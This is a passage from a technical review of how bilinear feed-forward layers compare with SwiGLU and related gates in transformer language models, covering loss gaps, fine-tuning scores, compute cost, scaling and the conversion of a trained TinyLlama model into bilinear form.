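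The final losses are harder to interpret because each comes from a single run. If fully trained models vary as much as the early ones did, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.011 nats in Shazeer's comparison and 0.006 nats in each of the others. The observed gaps would then be only 1.1 to 1.6 standard deviations. The average of the three final gaps, 0.010 nats, would be about twice its standard error.

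The variation at the end of training may be smaller. Fedus and colleagues included a ReLU model with relative attention in both sets of experiments, apparently with the same design, and its final losses were 1.838 and 1.840. A single pair isn't enough to establish the noise level, but it suggests that a gap of 0.01 nats would often reappear in a repeat experiment.

All three gaps shrank between the early and final readings:

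| Comparison | Early gap | Final gap | Early share of gain | Final share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | 0.016 | 0.012 | 70% | 71% |
| Fedus and colleagues, relative attention | 0.022 | 0.009 | 60% | 82% |
| Fedus and colleagues, learned positions | 0.012 | 0.010 | 84% | 83% |

The loss differences between these models shrank as training went on, so the narrower gap between bilinear and SwiGLU layers is not enough to conclude that bilinear layers catch up with longer training. SwiGLU's lead over ReLU also shrank, from 0.053 to 0.041 nats in Shazeer's models, and the bilinear layer's share of that lead hardly changed in two of the three comparisons. The bilinear layer gained on SwiGLU faster than this only in the relative-attention models, where the final measurement again comes from a single pair of runs.

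### Scores after fine-tuning

A lower loss is useful mainly if the model also performs better on tasks. Shazeer fine-tuned each fully trained model once on a mixture of GLUE and SuperGLUE, which are collections of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD, a set of questions about passages. He took his noise estimates from Raffel and colleagues, who had trained their baseline ten times.

| Test | ReLU | Bilinear | SwiGLU | Standard deviation between runs |
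|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 83.80 | 83.79 | 84.36 | 0.235 |
| SuperGLUE average | 72.76 | 73.81 | 74.56 | 0.416 |
| SQuAD, exact match | 83.18 | 83.82 | 83.42 | 0.343 |

A difference between two runs varies about 1.4 times as much as a single score. After adjusting for this, SwiGLU leads bilinear by 1.7 standard deviations on GLUE and 1.3 on SuperGLUE, while bilinear leads by 0.8 on SQuAD. None of these differences is convincing alone. The noise estimates are approximate here because Raffel and colleagues used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) during pretraining and fine-tuned on the tests separately.

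The bilinear layer looks worst on the GLUE average, where it scored no higher than ReLU despite its lower loss. That result depends on how the scores are combined. Shazeer reported each score from whichever checkpoint, a saved version of the model during fine-tuning, scored highest. Averaging his best scores for the eight GLUE tasks reduces SwiGLU's lead over the bilinear layer from 0.57 to 0.15 points. The bilinear model had the best scores of all eight models on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. On SuperGLUE, it matched or beat SwiGLU on five of the eight tasks but was almost eight points behind on WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to.

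Fedus and colleagues fine-tuned models on SuperGLUE, XSum (writing short summaries of news articles) and WebQuestions (answering factual questions from memory). They also trained separate models from scratch on WMT 2014 English-to-German translation.

| Test | ReLU | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, relative attention | 71.66 | 75.34 | 76.00 |
| SuperGLUE, learned positions | 69.72 | 71.23 | 70.90 |
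| XSum, relative attention | 17.78 | 17.97 | 18.20 |
| XSum, learned positions | 16.94 | 17.55 | 17.51 |
| WebQuestions, relative attention | 23.02 | 24.34 | 24.34 |
| WebQuestions, learned positions | 24.60 | 24.60 | 25.13 |
| WMT translation, relative attention | 26.62 | 26.53 | 27.02 |

SwiGLU scored higher than bilinear on SuperGLUE and XSum with relative attention, but slightly lower on both with learned positions. SuperGLUE scores probably vary more between runs than Raffel and colleagues estimated. Fedus and colleagues apparently trained the same ReLU model twice, and it scored 71.66 once and 74.14 the other time. That 2.48-point difference is nearly four times SwiGLU's 0.66-point lead over bilinear.

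WebQuestions is also a coarse measure. The scores move in steps of about 0.26 points, which implies a validation set of 378 questions. With relative attention, SwiGLU and bilinear answered the same number of questions correctly, five more than ReLU. With learned positions, SwiGLU answered two more than bilinear.

The translation results are the strongest sign that bilinear layers perform worse than SwiGLU layers. The bilinear model scored 0.49 BLEU points below SwiGLU (BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation) and slightly below ReLU. All four models with an activation function on the gate beat it by at least 0.34 points. Raffel and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.112 points between runs on English-to-German translation, so the gap to SwiGLU is about three times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. However, their models were pretrained and Fedus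 and colleagues' translation models were not, so the noise may differ. The translation scores also did not follow the order of the pretraining losses. Among the gated models, the sigmoid-gated one had both the highest translation score and the highest pretraining loss.

Fedus and colleagues found that lower perplexity generally went with better fine-tuned scores across all the architectures they tested. The rank correlation was 0.87 for SuperGLUE, 0.80 for XSum and 0.69 for WebQuestions. But those architectures' losses spanned several tenths of a nat, so the correlations are a weak guide to how models 0.01 nats apart would compare after fine-tuning.

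### One codebase and one set of training settings

The two studies agree, but they are not fully independent. Shazeer used the T5 code, and Fedus and colleagues used the T5 library with Mesh TensorFlow, which Shazeer helped create. He also co-authored their paper and the T5 paper. Fedus and colleagues warned that improvements to the transformer often fail to carry over between implementations, and noted that many of the helpful changes came from the codebase they were using. They advised testing new designs in several unrelated codebases.

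They also kept the training settings fixed for nearly all variants, including every feed-forward layer, reasoning that a useful change should work without special tuning. That is a fair test of a drop-in replacement, but it is less suited to finding the lowest loss a bilinear layer can reach, since its output grows differently from SwiGLU's and it may need a different learning rate or initial scale. Tuning can change the loss by much more than the gap between the two layers. When Fedus and colleagues tried 25 configurations of another architecture, the Universal Transformer, its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265. That drop of 0.135 nats is more than ten times the final gap between bilinear and SwiGLU, although part of it came from changes to the model itself and only two configurations improved on the original. Tuning could also help SwiGLU, so results from fixed settings don't show whether tuning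 would widen or narrow the gap.

Both studies also used models of roughly the same size, so they cannot show how the gap changes with scale. SwiGLU's growing lead over squared ReLU in *Training nGPT* shows that such gaps can change.

Span filling also differs from next-token prediction, the task most current language models learn. The encoder can use text on both sides of a missing span, which a decoder-only model cannot do. A loss gap of 0.01 nats on missing spans may therefore differ in next-token prediction. Later studies measured the next-token gap directly.

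### A larger gap without attention

Dauphin and colleagues measured next-word prediction in a convolutional network trained on the Google Billion Word dataset, which has shuffled English sentences and a vocabulary of over 800,000 words. Perplexity was 115 with linear layers, 61 with bilinear layers, and about 41 with sigmoid-gated layers. The gap between bilinear and sigmoid-gated layers is roughly 0.4 nats per word, about 40 times the gap between bilinear and SwiGLU layers in the transformers. Multiplication alone brought about 60% of the improvement from linear to sigmoid-gated layers, measured in nats.

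The sigmoid is unlikely to explain the larger gap, since sigmoid gates did worse than bilinear layers in all three transformer comparisons. The rest of the network is a more plausible cause. Dauphin and colleagues' network had no attention, and its convolutional layers combined nearby words with fixed weights. Without the sigmoid, it could compute only a polynomial of its input before the final softmax. A transformer with bilinear layers still has normalization and a softmax in every attention layer, so removing the gate's activation function raises its loss much less.

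Bilinear layers may also have been harder to train. Their output grows quadratically with their input, and this growth compounds over many layers unless something like a sigmoid gate limits it. Dauphin and colleagues also used learning rates of 1 or more and normalized the weights, whereas transformers normalize activations between layers. They did not test either explanation.

The units account for some of the difference, because a word often consists of several tokens, so a gap per word is larger than the same gap per token. But this effect is too small to turn a gap of 0.01 nats into one of 0.4. In a separate comparison on the same dataset with 100 hours of training, ReLU layers were only about 5 perplexity points behind sigmoid-gated ones. If the two experiments are comparable, bilinear layers did worse than ReLU in this network, although they did better than ReLU in the transformers.

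## Decoder-only models at equal data, equal time and larger size

Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear, ReGLU and SwiGLU layers in a small decoder-only model with about 30 million parameters. The model had six layers, vectors of length 512 and 2048 hidden units in each feed-forward layer. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by language models.

They compared the layers both after training each model for the same number of epochs (passes through the data) and after training each for the same length of time.

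| Final loss | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal epochs | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

At equal epochs, SwiGLU's loss was 0.016 nats lower than the bilinear layer's, a difference of 1.2% in loss and about 1.6% in perplexity. The final gaps in the encoder-decoder ablations were smaller, at 0.009 to 0.012 nats. ReGLU, which sets negative gate values to zero, closed only about a third of the gap between the bilinear layer and SwiGLU.

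Pearce and colleagues report one loss for each setting and no measure of chance variation. Ge and colleagues trained models of the same size three times each on other data, and the final losses had standard deviations of at most 0.004 nats. If Pearce and colleagues' runs varied by that much, the gap of 0.016 would be about three times the standard deviation of a difference between two runs. Pearce and colleagues also say the results held at every size they tried, but they don't list the sizes or losses.

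The text was also unusually easy to predict. Pearce and colleagues removed duplicate and corrupted stories, and their tokenizer used only lower-case letters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Models trained on web text handle many more tokens and topics, and the gap between bilinear and SwiGLU layers could be larger or smaller there.

### Counting the operations

Pearce and colleagues describe bilinear layers as 6% less data-efficient than SwiGLU but "equally compute efficient". SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs. When both models trained for the same time, SwiGLU's advantage almost disappeared, so each SwiGLU epoch must have taken about 6% longer than a bilinear epoch.

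The extra arithmetic in SwiGLU is far too small to explain this. The three matrices of one feed-forward layer contain 3 × 512 × 2048 weights, or about 3.15 million. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so the matrix products take about 6.3 million operations per token. Swish acts on 2048 gate values and takes about five operations for each (a change of sign, an exponential, an addition, a division and a multiplication). This adds about 10,000 operations, or 0.16% of the matrix arithmetic. Even if an exponential counted as twenty additions, the share would stay below 1%.

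The equal-epoch comparison therefore also matches compute, and it shows a gap of 0.016 nats. The compute efficiency that Pearce and colleagues describe is efficiency in training time. The ReGLU results support this reading, because ReGLU also lost its lead when training time was equal, even though ReLU needs only one comparison per hidden unit.

Moving data is a more likely cause of the delay. A GPU runs a series of small programs called kernels, each of which reads its inputs from memory and writes its results back. To multiply gate and value, a bilinear layer reads 2 × 2048 numbers per token and writes 2048, a total of 6,144. If Swish has its own kernel, that kernel reads and writes the gate values once more, which raises the total to 10,240. A fused kernel, which Pearce and colleagues mention as a possible improvement, applies Swish and multiplies in one step, which brings the total back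 to 6,144.

Other experiments show how much the software matters. Ge and colleagues replaced the Swish gate in a 30-million-parameter model with another smooth function and kept all the matrices. Without a fused kernel for the new gate, training throughput fell by 10.5% and peak memory use rose by 18.8%. By contrast, *Untie squared ReLU variant* describes a feed-forward layer with 50% more arithmetic than its baseline that made each training step only about 18% longer, partly because attention and data movement take time too.

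The delay from a separate Swish kernel should also matter less in wider models. For vectors of length d, each hidden unit needs 6d operations for the matrix products and about five for Swish, so the ratio of Swish to matrix operations falls from 0.16% at d = 512 to 0.02% at d = 4096. The extra data movement per hidden unit also stays constant while the matrix work grows. In the larger encoder-decoder models of *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, which ran on different software, the bilinear layer was already less than 2% faster than SwiGLU.

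With an efficient implementation, a bilinear model that needs 6% more epochs also needs about 6% more time. The extra epochs repeat the same text, so the result does not directly show how much new text a bilinear model would need to catch up. In the TinyStories setup that Pearce and colleagues describe, the model made five passes over the data, about 2 billion tokens in all.

### Models with 500 million parameters

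*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, published between November 2025 and March 2026) reports a larger comparison. Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, a dataset of web pages, and recorded when each reached a loss of 3.0. The models combined either SwiGLU or bilinear feed-forward layers with either softmax or bilinear attention.

Bilinear attention is a separate change from the bilinear feed-forward layer. An ordinary attention head computes one score for each pair of tokens and passes the scores through a softmax. Riggs's version uses no softmax. It computes two scores for each pair, from two sets of query and key matrices, and multiplies them. Riggs calls a model with both changes a tensor transformer.

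Riggs's main result is that the tensor model needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss. This figure includes the effect of changing attention. He found SwiGLU and bilinear layers "basically the same", but bilinear attention did slightly worse, even though its extra query and key matrices gave those models 10% more parameters. One of his example models has 18 layers and vectors of length 1152. The extra matrices in that model would hold 2 × 1152² × 18, or about 48 million weights, which is consistent with his 10%.

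Riggs needed only 4% more batches when he changed both attention and the feed-forward layers. On the scaling curve from *Training nGPT*, a gap of 0.01 nats at a loss of 3.0 would correspond to about 6% more compute, so his result suggests a smaller gap than the encoder-decoder ablations found. But he seems to have trained each model once, and a chance variation of 0.005 nats would change the amount of data needed by about 3%. His runs therefore cannot distinguish a gap of 0.005 nats from no gap.

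Riggs first tried models about the size of GPT-2 small, where the tensor variants did much worse, but he warns against concluding that they improve with scale. His code came from modded-nanoGPT, a public project whose contributors compete to train a model of that size as quickly as possible. He thinks its settings suit softmax attention at exactly that size, and that a fair test would need a larger search over training settings and some architecture changes.

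This explanation is more convincing for attention than for the feed-forward layers. Modded-nanoGPT normally uses squared ReLU in its feed-forward layers, so its contributors did not tune the settings for SwiGLU or bilinear layers. The poor results at the smaller size apply to the tensor variants as a group, and bilinear attention may be the main cause.

*Untie squared ReLU variant* gives some idea of how new feed-forward layers perform in this codebase. Its layer multiplies the outputs of two ReLU projections, so it matches a bilinear layer when both projections are positive and gives zero otherwise. In models with 124 million parameters and equal feed-forward size, two runs ended at losses of 3.6034 and 3.6065, compared with 3.5919 for squared ReLU. The difference of 0.012 to 0.015 nats is about as large as the bilinear gap in other studies. However, the experimenters had not tuned the learning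 rate for the new layer, and the runs used different software versions. One commenter advised them to leave the repository because its settings are "in a sense overfit".

Riggs also tried differential attention, which according to earlier work needs about 36% fewer tokens than standard attention. In his setup it was about 100% worse, and he suspected the model size, the training settings or an error in his code. A method that did well elsewhere can evidently fail badly in quick, cheap tests like his. All his experiments together cost about $500 on eight H100 GPUs.

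In a later post, *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models*, Riggs estimates that tensor transformers are "conservatively 90% as efficient" as normal ones, which would mean about 11% more compute for the same result. He expects bilinear attention to make more difference than bilinear feed-forward layers, because it spreads attention over more tokens than softmax does.

### The effect of other gate shapes

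Ge and colleagues' experiments help in judging the size of these small gaps. Their fading gate, MemGLU, is a constant times tanh(g) · sech(g) and peaks at g = 0.88. At each model size, they used three random seeds, and for each seed they trained a SwiGLU model and a MemGLU model from the same initial weights on the same data in the same order. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over the three runs.

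| Parameters | Training tokens | SwiGLU loss | MemGLU loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 50 million | 5.7267 (0.0077) | 5.7203 (0.0024) | −0.0064 |
| 30 million | 500 million | 3.5540 (0.0002) | 3.5583 (0.0038) | +0.0043 |

Pearce and colleagues found a gap of 0.016 nats in a model similar in size to the larger one here, almost four times MemGLU's gap of 0.0043. This suggests that removing the gate's activation function raises loss more than replacing it with a very different curve.

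Like a bilinear layer, a MemGLU layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x. Its gate function is odd, so negating x reverses the sign of both factors and leaves their product unchanged. Yet MemGLU's loss stayed within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's at both sizes.

If MemGLU does nearly as well as SwiGLU without being able to respond differently to x and −x, that ability cannot matter much in these models, which weakens it as an explanation for the bilinear gap. The gap may instead arise because a bilinear layer can compute only quadratic functions, or because its output grows quickly for large inputs of either sign. MemGLU has neither limit, so its good results do not show that a bilinear layer would do equally well.

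In the smallest models, the gate's scale affected the loss more than its shape did. For the main comparison, Ge and colleagues multiplied the MemGLU gate by about 0.60 so that its average size at the start of training matched SwiGLU's. Without this correction, the loss at 9 million parameters was another 0.024 nats lower. These models trained on very little text, so the advantage might not last with more training. Still, the result is another reason to adjust the initial scale when comparing bilinear layers with SwiGLU.

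A larger experiment with another gate also found small differences. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compares two 393-million-parameter models, each trained once on 10 billion tokens. One used SwiGLU, and the other used SiTU-GLU, which keeps the sigmoid but smoothly limits the gate to values between −4 and 4 and the value projection to values between −25 and 25. SwiGLU scored higher on five of six tests, by between 0.04 and 1.4 percentage points, and SiTU-GLU scored 0.7 points higher on the other. The limits change only large values, so SiTU-GLU is an even smaller change to SwiGLU than MemGLU is.

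Changing the gate after training raises the loss much more than training with a different gate from the start. Ge and colleagues stopped the gate's output from growing for inputs above 0.88 in their trained 30-million-parameter SwiGLU models, and the loss rose by 0.12 nats. Setting those outputs to zero raised it by 0.96 nats. Models trained with MemGLU had a loss only 0.004 nats higher than the SwiGLU models. Ge and colleagues concluded that a model adapts during training to whatever gate it has.

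### The cost of a 1% difference in loss

*Training nGPT* estimates that a 1% lower loss is equivalent to a 20–25% speedup in pretraining. On the same scaling curve, the encoder-decoder gaps of 0.5% to 0.7% would correspond to about 10–14% more compute, and the 1.2% gap that Pearce and colleagues reported would correspond to about 25% more.

But Pearce and colleagues found that SwiGLU needed only 6% fewer epochs to match the bilinear model, so the two ways of converting the loss gap into compute differ by a factor of about four. One reason may be that they lowered the learning rate steadily during training, which tends to make loss fall quickly near the end. If they read the 6% from the last part of a single SwiGLU run, it would underestimate how much extra training would close the gap. The nGPT curve is also an imperfect guide, because it describes models that grow in size and training data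 together, and on very different text. The range from 6% to 25% shows how uncertain it is to convert a small loss gap into compute.

The nGPT study is also a warning about changes with scale. It compared squared ReLU and SwiGLU at six sizes:

| Total parameters | Training tokens | SwiGLU's lead, training loss | SwiGLU's lead, validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 0.42% | 0.38% |
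| 2 billion | 140 billion | 0.63% | 0.64% |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 0.50% | 0.49% |
| 7 billion | 310 billion | 0.69% | 0.65% |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 0.92% | 0.94% |
| 30 billion | 1,000 billion | 0.99% | 0.82% |

SwiGLU's lead more than doubled over this range, though not steadily. It shrank between 2 and 4 billion parameters, and on validation text it shrank again at the largest size. Loshchilov and Ginsburg had only about 500 billion different tokens, so the largest model saw most of its training text at least twice, which worsened its results on new text. Training length grew with model size, and either could have widened the lead. The models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the largest used 3.2 billion per token.

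A comparison at 1 billion parameters would have shown less than half of SwiGLU's eventual advantage in training loss. A comparison at that size could also understate SwiGLU's advantage over bilinear layers, but this experiment gives no direct evidence of that. If SwiGLU's lead over squared ReLU grew because of its separate value projection, which squared ReLU lacks, a bilinear layer would share the benefit. A bilinear layer would fall behind as squared ReLU did if the lead grew because of Swish.

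The nGPT architecture might also suit bilinear layers better than a standard transformer does. It scales vectors to a fixed length before they enter a feed-forward layer and rescales the layer's output, so a bilinear layer's output could not grow with the length of its input. The gap between bilinear and SwiGLU layers might therefore be smaller in an nGPT model than in a standard one.

### No scaling law for bilinear layers

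There appears to be no published scaling law for bilinear layers, and no published language model above 1 billion parameters trained from scratch with them. Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear models with 162 and 335 million parameters on about 32 billion tokens of FineWeb. They did not train SwiGLU versions, so their results show that bilinear models can be trained at these sizes, but not how much bilinear layers increase the loss relative to SwiGLU.

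The gap was smaller in the larger models, but the experiments differed in almost everything else, so size may not be the reason. The gap was 1.2% of the loss at 30 million parameters, between 0.5% and 0.7% at about 220 million, and close to zero at 500 million. The smallest model was trained on children's stories, the middle ones were encoder-decoder models trained to fill in missing spans, and the largest predicted web text with settings from a speed contest. The only report on size within a single study is Pearce and colleagues' remark that their results held at all the sizes they tried, which gives no sign of a shrinking gap.

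Developers do test gates at much larger scales. Jiang and colleagues ran scaling-law experiments and then trained models with 7.9 and 124 billion parameters to compare SwiGLU, a clipped version of SwiGLU and their own gate, PowLU. They did not include bilinear layers, which would have needed no new matrices or changes in width. A fourth set of runs with these layers could have measured the gap between bilinear and SwiGLU layers at several sizes under the same conditions.

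Interpretability researchers have had other priorities. Riggs estimated in a comment that about four or five people work full time on tensor networks for interpretability, and said he would want a few of them to study scaling laws only if there were a hundred. To study a bilinear model above 1 billion parameters, Pearce and colleagues started from TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters already trained on 3 trillion tokens, and gradually removed its Swish function.

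## Turning a trained SwiGLU model into a bilinear one

Training a large bilinear model from scratch takes a lot of compute and does not help explain existing SwiGLU models. Pearce and colleagues instead converted a trained SwiGLU model by removing its Swish function during a short period of further training. The resulting bilinear model had a loss about 0.05 nats higher than that of an unconverted control.

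### Lowering β during fine-tuning

The method gradually lowers Swish's parameter β from 1 to 0 while training the model further on ordinary next-token prediction. Shazeer fixed β at 1 in his transformer layers, as most later models do, so the model's output is unchanged at the start of conversion. β then falls in small steps, and the weights adjust to each new gate function. At β = 0, the gate function is z/2 and every feed-forward layer is bilinear. Training continues at β = 0 to recover some of the lost accuracy. The same method should work for models with GELU gates, because Swish with β ≈ 1.7 closely approximates GELU.

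The table shows one hidden unit with a value of 3 and four different gates, before the weights have adjusted.

| Gate | Output at β = 1 | Output at β = 0.5 | Output at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.96 | 17.15 | 9 |
| 2 | 5.28 | 4.39 | 3 |
| −2 | −0.72 | −1.61 | −3 |
| −6 | −0.04 | −0.85 | −9 |

Large positive gates lose half their output, and large negative gates, whose output Swish had kept near zero, now produce outputs as large in magnitude as those of positive gates. The output falls by the same amount for a gate and its negative, by 2.28 for gates of 2 and −2 and by 8.96 for gates of 6 and −6. This happens because Swish is z/2 plus a remainder that is the same for z and −z, and lowering β to zero removes the remainder. *SPA* (2026) uses this symmetry for computation on encrypted data.

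Doubling the output matrix P would bring the result for the gate of 6 back to 18, but the gate of −6 would then give −18 instead of almost nothing. No rescaling can restore both results, so the model has to learn to work without suppressing negative gates.

If β decreases steadily, most of this change happens in the second half of the schedule. At the halfway point, the unit with a gate of 2 has gone through 39% of its total change, and the unit with a gate of 6 only 9%. The layer can also still compute its original function as long as β is above zero, if its weights are rescaled. At β = 0.1, for example, multiplying the gate weights by 10 and dividing P by 10 restores that function exactly.

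### The TinyLlama experiments

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) reported the first results in a workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*. They converted TinyLlama-1.1B, which has 22 layers with 5,632 hidden units each, on a single GPU using text from FineWeb. One run set β to zero at the start, and another lowered it steadily from 1 to 0. Both had reached the same loss after about 105 million tokens. They then trained a converted model for up to 500 million tokens.

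| Version of TinyLlama | FineWeb tokens | Validation loss | Difference from fine-tuned SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SwiGLU | 0 | 2.559 | +0.265 |
| Fine-tuned SwiGLU | 105 million | 2.294 | 0 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 | +0.156 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 | +0.060 |

Both bilinear versions predicted FineWeb text better than the original TinyLlama did, but the improvement came from training on FineWeb, not from the conversion. TinyLlama had been pretrained on a different mixture of web text and code, and fine-tuning it on FineWeb without converting it lowered its loss by 0.265 nats. Compared fairly, with the SwiGLU model fine-tuned on the same number of tokens, the bilinear model had a loss 0.156 nats higher and a perplexity 17% higher. The last row compares 500 million tokens with 105 million, but Pearce and colleagues report that the SwiGLU model had stopped improving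 by then and the bilinear one had not.

The workshop paper concludes that converted models "achieve the expected loss for a pretrained bilinear model". The experiment does not support this, because it included no bilinear TinyLlama trained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues later trained TinyStories models from scratch, and the loss gap between bilinear and SwiGLU layers was 0.016 nats, about a quarter of the smallest gap in the table.

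The later experiment, in an appendix to *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, had a better control: a model trained alongside the converted one with β fixed. Pearce and colleagues lowered β linearly in the converted model over the first 120 million tokens of FineWeb, then trained it for another 280 million at β = 0. Its final loss was about 0.05 nats higher than the control's, and the gap was still shrinking. They dropped the claim about the expected loss and wrote that a better schedule and longer training would probably narrow the gap.

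Lowering β gradually may not help, since the abrupt switch did equally well in the workshop runs. But the gradual run reached β = 0 only at the end of training and had no time to recover, so the comparison may have missed an advantage that would appear with more training. The later experiment allowed time for recovery, but it used only one schedule and had no abrupt version for comparison.

### What a gap of 0.05 nats means

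The conversion used 400 million tokens, or 0.013% of the 3 trillion in TinyLlama's pretraining. A 5% increase in perplexity is a good result for so little training. It shows that most of what a SwiGLU model has learned can be recovered without Swish, at least as measured by loss on one kind of text.

The remaining gap of 0.05 nats is still large compared with the differences between models trained from scratch. Those were 0.009 to 0.016 nats, and *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* found almost none at 500 million parameters. Based on the scaling curve in *Training nGPT*, making up 0.05 nats at a loss near 2.3 would take about 50% more pretraining compute, though that curve describes very different models. A developer would be unlikely to accept this gap in a deployed model, but a researcher who only wants a bilinear model to study might accept it to avoid pretraining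 one.

Longer training might narrow the gap further, but by how much is a guess. In the workshop runs, the gap shrank from 0.156 to 0.060 nats as the number of tokens grew almost fivefold. At that rate, it would reach 0.016 nats after about 4 billion tokens, which is still less than 0.2% of TinyLlama's pretraining. But two measurements are too few to establish a trend, and the gap could level off well before that.

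The low learning rate may also have limited the model's performance. The workshop runs used a constant rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, 200 times smaller than the starting rate Pearce and colleagues used to train bilinear models on FineWeb from scratch. A low rate keeps the model close to its original weights, but it also makes the weights adapt slowly to the new gate.

### Replacing whole layers with linear maps

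In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) went further than removing Swish by replacing feed-forward layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models with linear maps. He recorded a layer's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and fitted the linear map that best predicted the outputs. He then measured how much the model's perplexity rose when he replaced only that layer with the map. Layers are numbered from 0.

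| Model | Cheapest layer tested | Most expensive layer tested | Layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% (layer 8) | +12.3% (layer 23) | no figure |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.38% (layer 5) | +3.7% (layer 31) | +1.77% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% (layer 5) | +117.9% (layer 2) | +16.9% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% (layer 12) | +28.6% (layer 6) | +9.5% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% (layer 6) | +31.7% (layer 2) | +27.1% |
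| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% (layer 10) | +513% (layer 0) | +513% |

Most layers in the middle of the larger models can be replaced with little harm to performance. A few layers depend heavily on their nonlinearity, and these layers vary between models. In GPT-2 Large, replacing the first layer worsens performance by less than 2%, and in three of the four Pythia models, replacing some later layer does more harm than replacing the first. Balogh's introduction calls the first layer of GPT-2 Medium "catastrophic", but this claim is less well supported because his results for that model start at layer 1 and leave out the first layer.

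The need for nonlinearity also varies across tokens. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the loss by only 0.003 nats on the median token, but by 0.45 nats at the 95th percentile. For the converted TinyLlama, Pearce and colleagues report only an average gap of 0.05 nats, which could reflect a small increase on every token or a large increase on a few.

The increases in loss add up when several layers become linear. Balogh made 12 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers linear, one at a time with brief fine-tuning after each, and perplexity ended 72% higher. This is a loss increase of 0.54 nats, compared with 0.05 for TinyLlama, where all 22 layers became bilinear. But Balogh fine-tuned on only about 20,000 tokens, so much of the difference may come from the training.

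He also reports that a model with four linear layers, after much longer fine-tuning, had a perplexity 10.2% lower than the original GPT-2 Medium, and concludes that the removed layers had been harmful. His own control contradicts this, because fine-tuning the unmodified model lowered perplexity by 14.8%, while the model with linear layers lowered it by only 13.5% even after further training. Another version lowered it by 17.3%, more than the control, but that version kept the original layers and mixed their output with that of the linear maps.

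The same experiment suggests that the TinyLlama result may not hold on other kinds of text. Making the four layers linear raised perplexity on LAMBADA, a test based on fiction, by 36.7%. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia brought perplexity on Wikipedia text below the original model's, but left perplexity on LAMBADA 38.6% above the original's. Balogh attributes the LAMBADA increase to the change of text rather than the linear layers, but nearly all of it was present before fine-tuning began. Pearce and colleagues tested their converted model only on FineWeb, the dataset they had fine-tuned it on. TinyLlama was also pretrained on code, and its loss on code may have risen by much more than 0.05 nats.

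### Why a linear GELU layer is not a bilinear layer

The good performance of bilinear layers is not independent evidence that the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 and Pythia are nearly linear, though Balogh cites it as such, because those models have no gates. GELU splits into z/2 and a remainder, as Swish does. Dropping the remainder from an ungated layer collapses its two weight matrices into one linear map, so input features can no longer interact. A SwiGLU layer without the remainder still multiplies the gate by the value, which lets every pair of input features interact. In the convolutional network of Dauphin and colleagues, using bilinear layers instead of linear ones cut perplexity by almost half.

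The methods also differ. Balogh fitted a new matrix to the layer's behaviour on a sample of text, rather than removing GELU from the existing layer, and kept that matrix frozen during later fine-tuning. Lowering β keeps the original gate, value and output matrices and lets them all adapt.

Balogh's results suggest a variation on the TinyLlama experiment. If a few layers cause most of the damage, a researcher could leave those as SwiGLU and convert only the rest. It is hard to predict which layers they would be. Balogh suspects that Pythia's layers are harder to replace than GPT-2's partly because Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, whereas GPT-2 runs attention first. He names Pythia's rotary position encoding as another possible cause. Llama-type models also use rotary encoding but run attention first, and he tested none of them.

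### Polynomial gates for encrypted text

Few others seem to have worked on converting models to bilinear layers. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) discusses Pearce and colleagues' work but states that obtaining a bilinear layer "requires training from scratch", despite their TinyLlama experiments.

Cryptography researchers convert SwiGLU models into polynomial form for a different reason. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server run a model on text it cannot read, but the server cannot directly evaluate functions like Swish (also called SiLU). *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) therefore expresses SiLU, softmax and normalization as polynomials or iterative arithmetic. *Cachemir* (2026) approximates SiLU with composite polynomials, which feed the result of one polynomial into another, and its test models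 include TinyLlama-1.1B.

These conversions are designed to reproduce Swish as closely as possible, which keeps the model's behaviour but gives up the simplicity that interpretability researchers want. Multiplying a gate polynomial of degree n by the value makes the layer a polynomial of degree n + 1 in its input. Only a gate of degree 1 reduces the layer to a table of interactions between pairs of input features. The simplest non-constant approximation of what remains of Swish after the linear term is a multiple of z², and even that would add interactions among three input features at a time.

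### Whether the original features survive

A converted model can help explain the original only if the two compute their predictions in similar ways. Pearce and colleagues warned that fine-tuning "may alter knowledge and circuits in a way we cannot predict" and recommended using and studying the bilinear model itself. Neither of their papers compares the model's features before and after conversion, and no one else appears to have published such a comparison.

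A small difference in loss does not show that a converted model works the way the original did. In the 30-million-parameter models of Ge and colleagues, SwiGLU and the fading gate reached almost the same loss, and gate values above 0.88 were about equally common with both. But those values accounted for 55% of the summed squares of the gate-value products with SwiGLU and only 8.6% with the fading gate, so the two kinds of model had learned to use their gates differently. These models were trained from scratch, however, whereas a converted model starts from the original's weights and may stay close to them.

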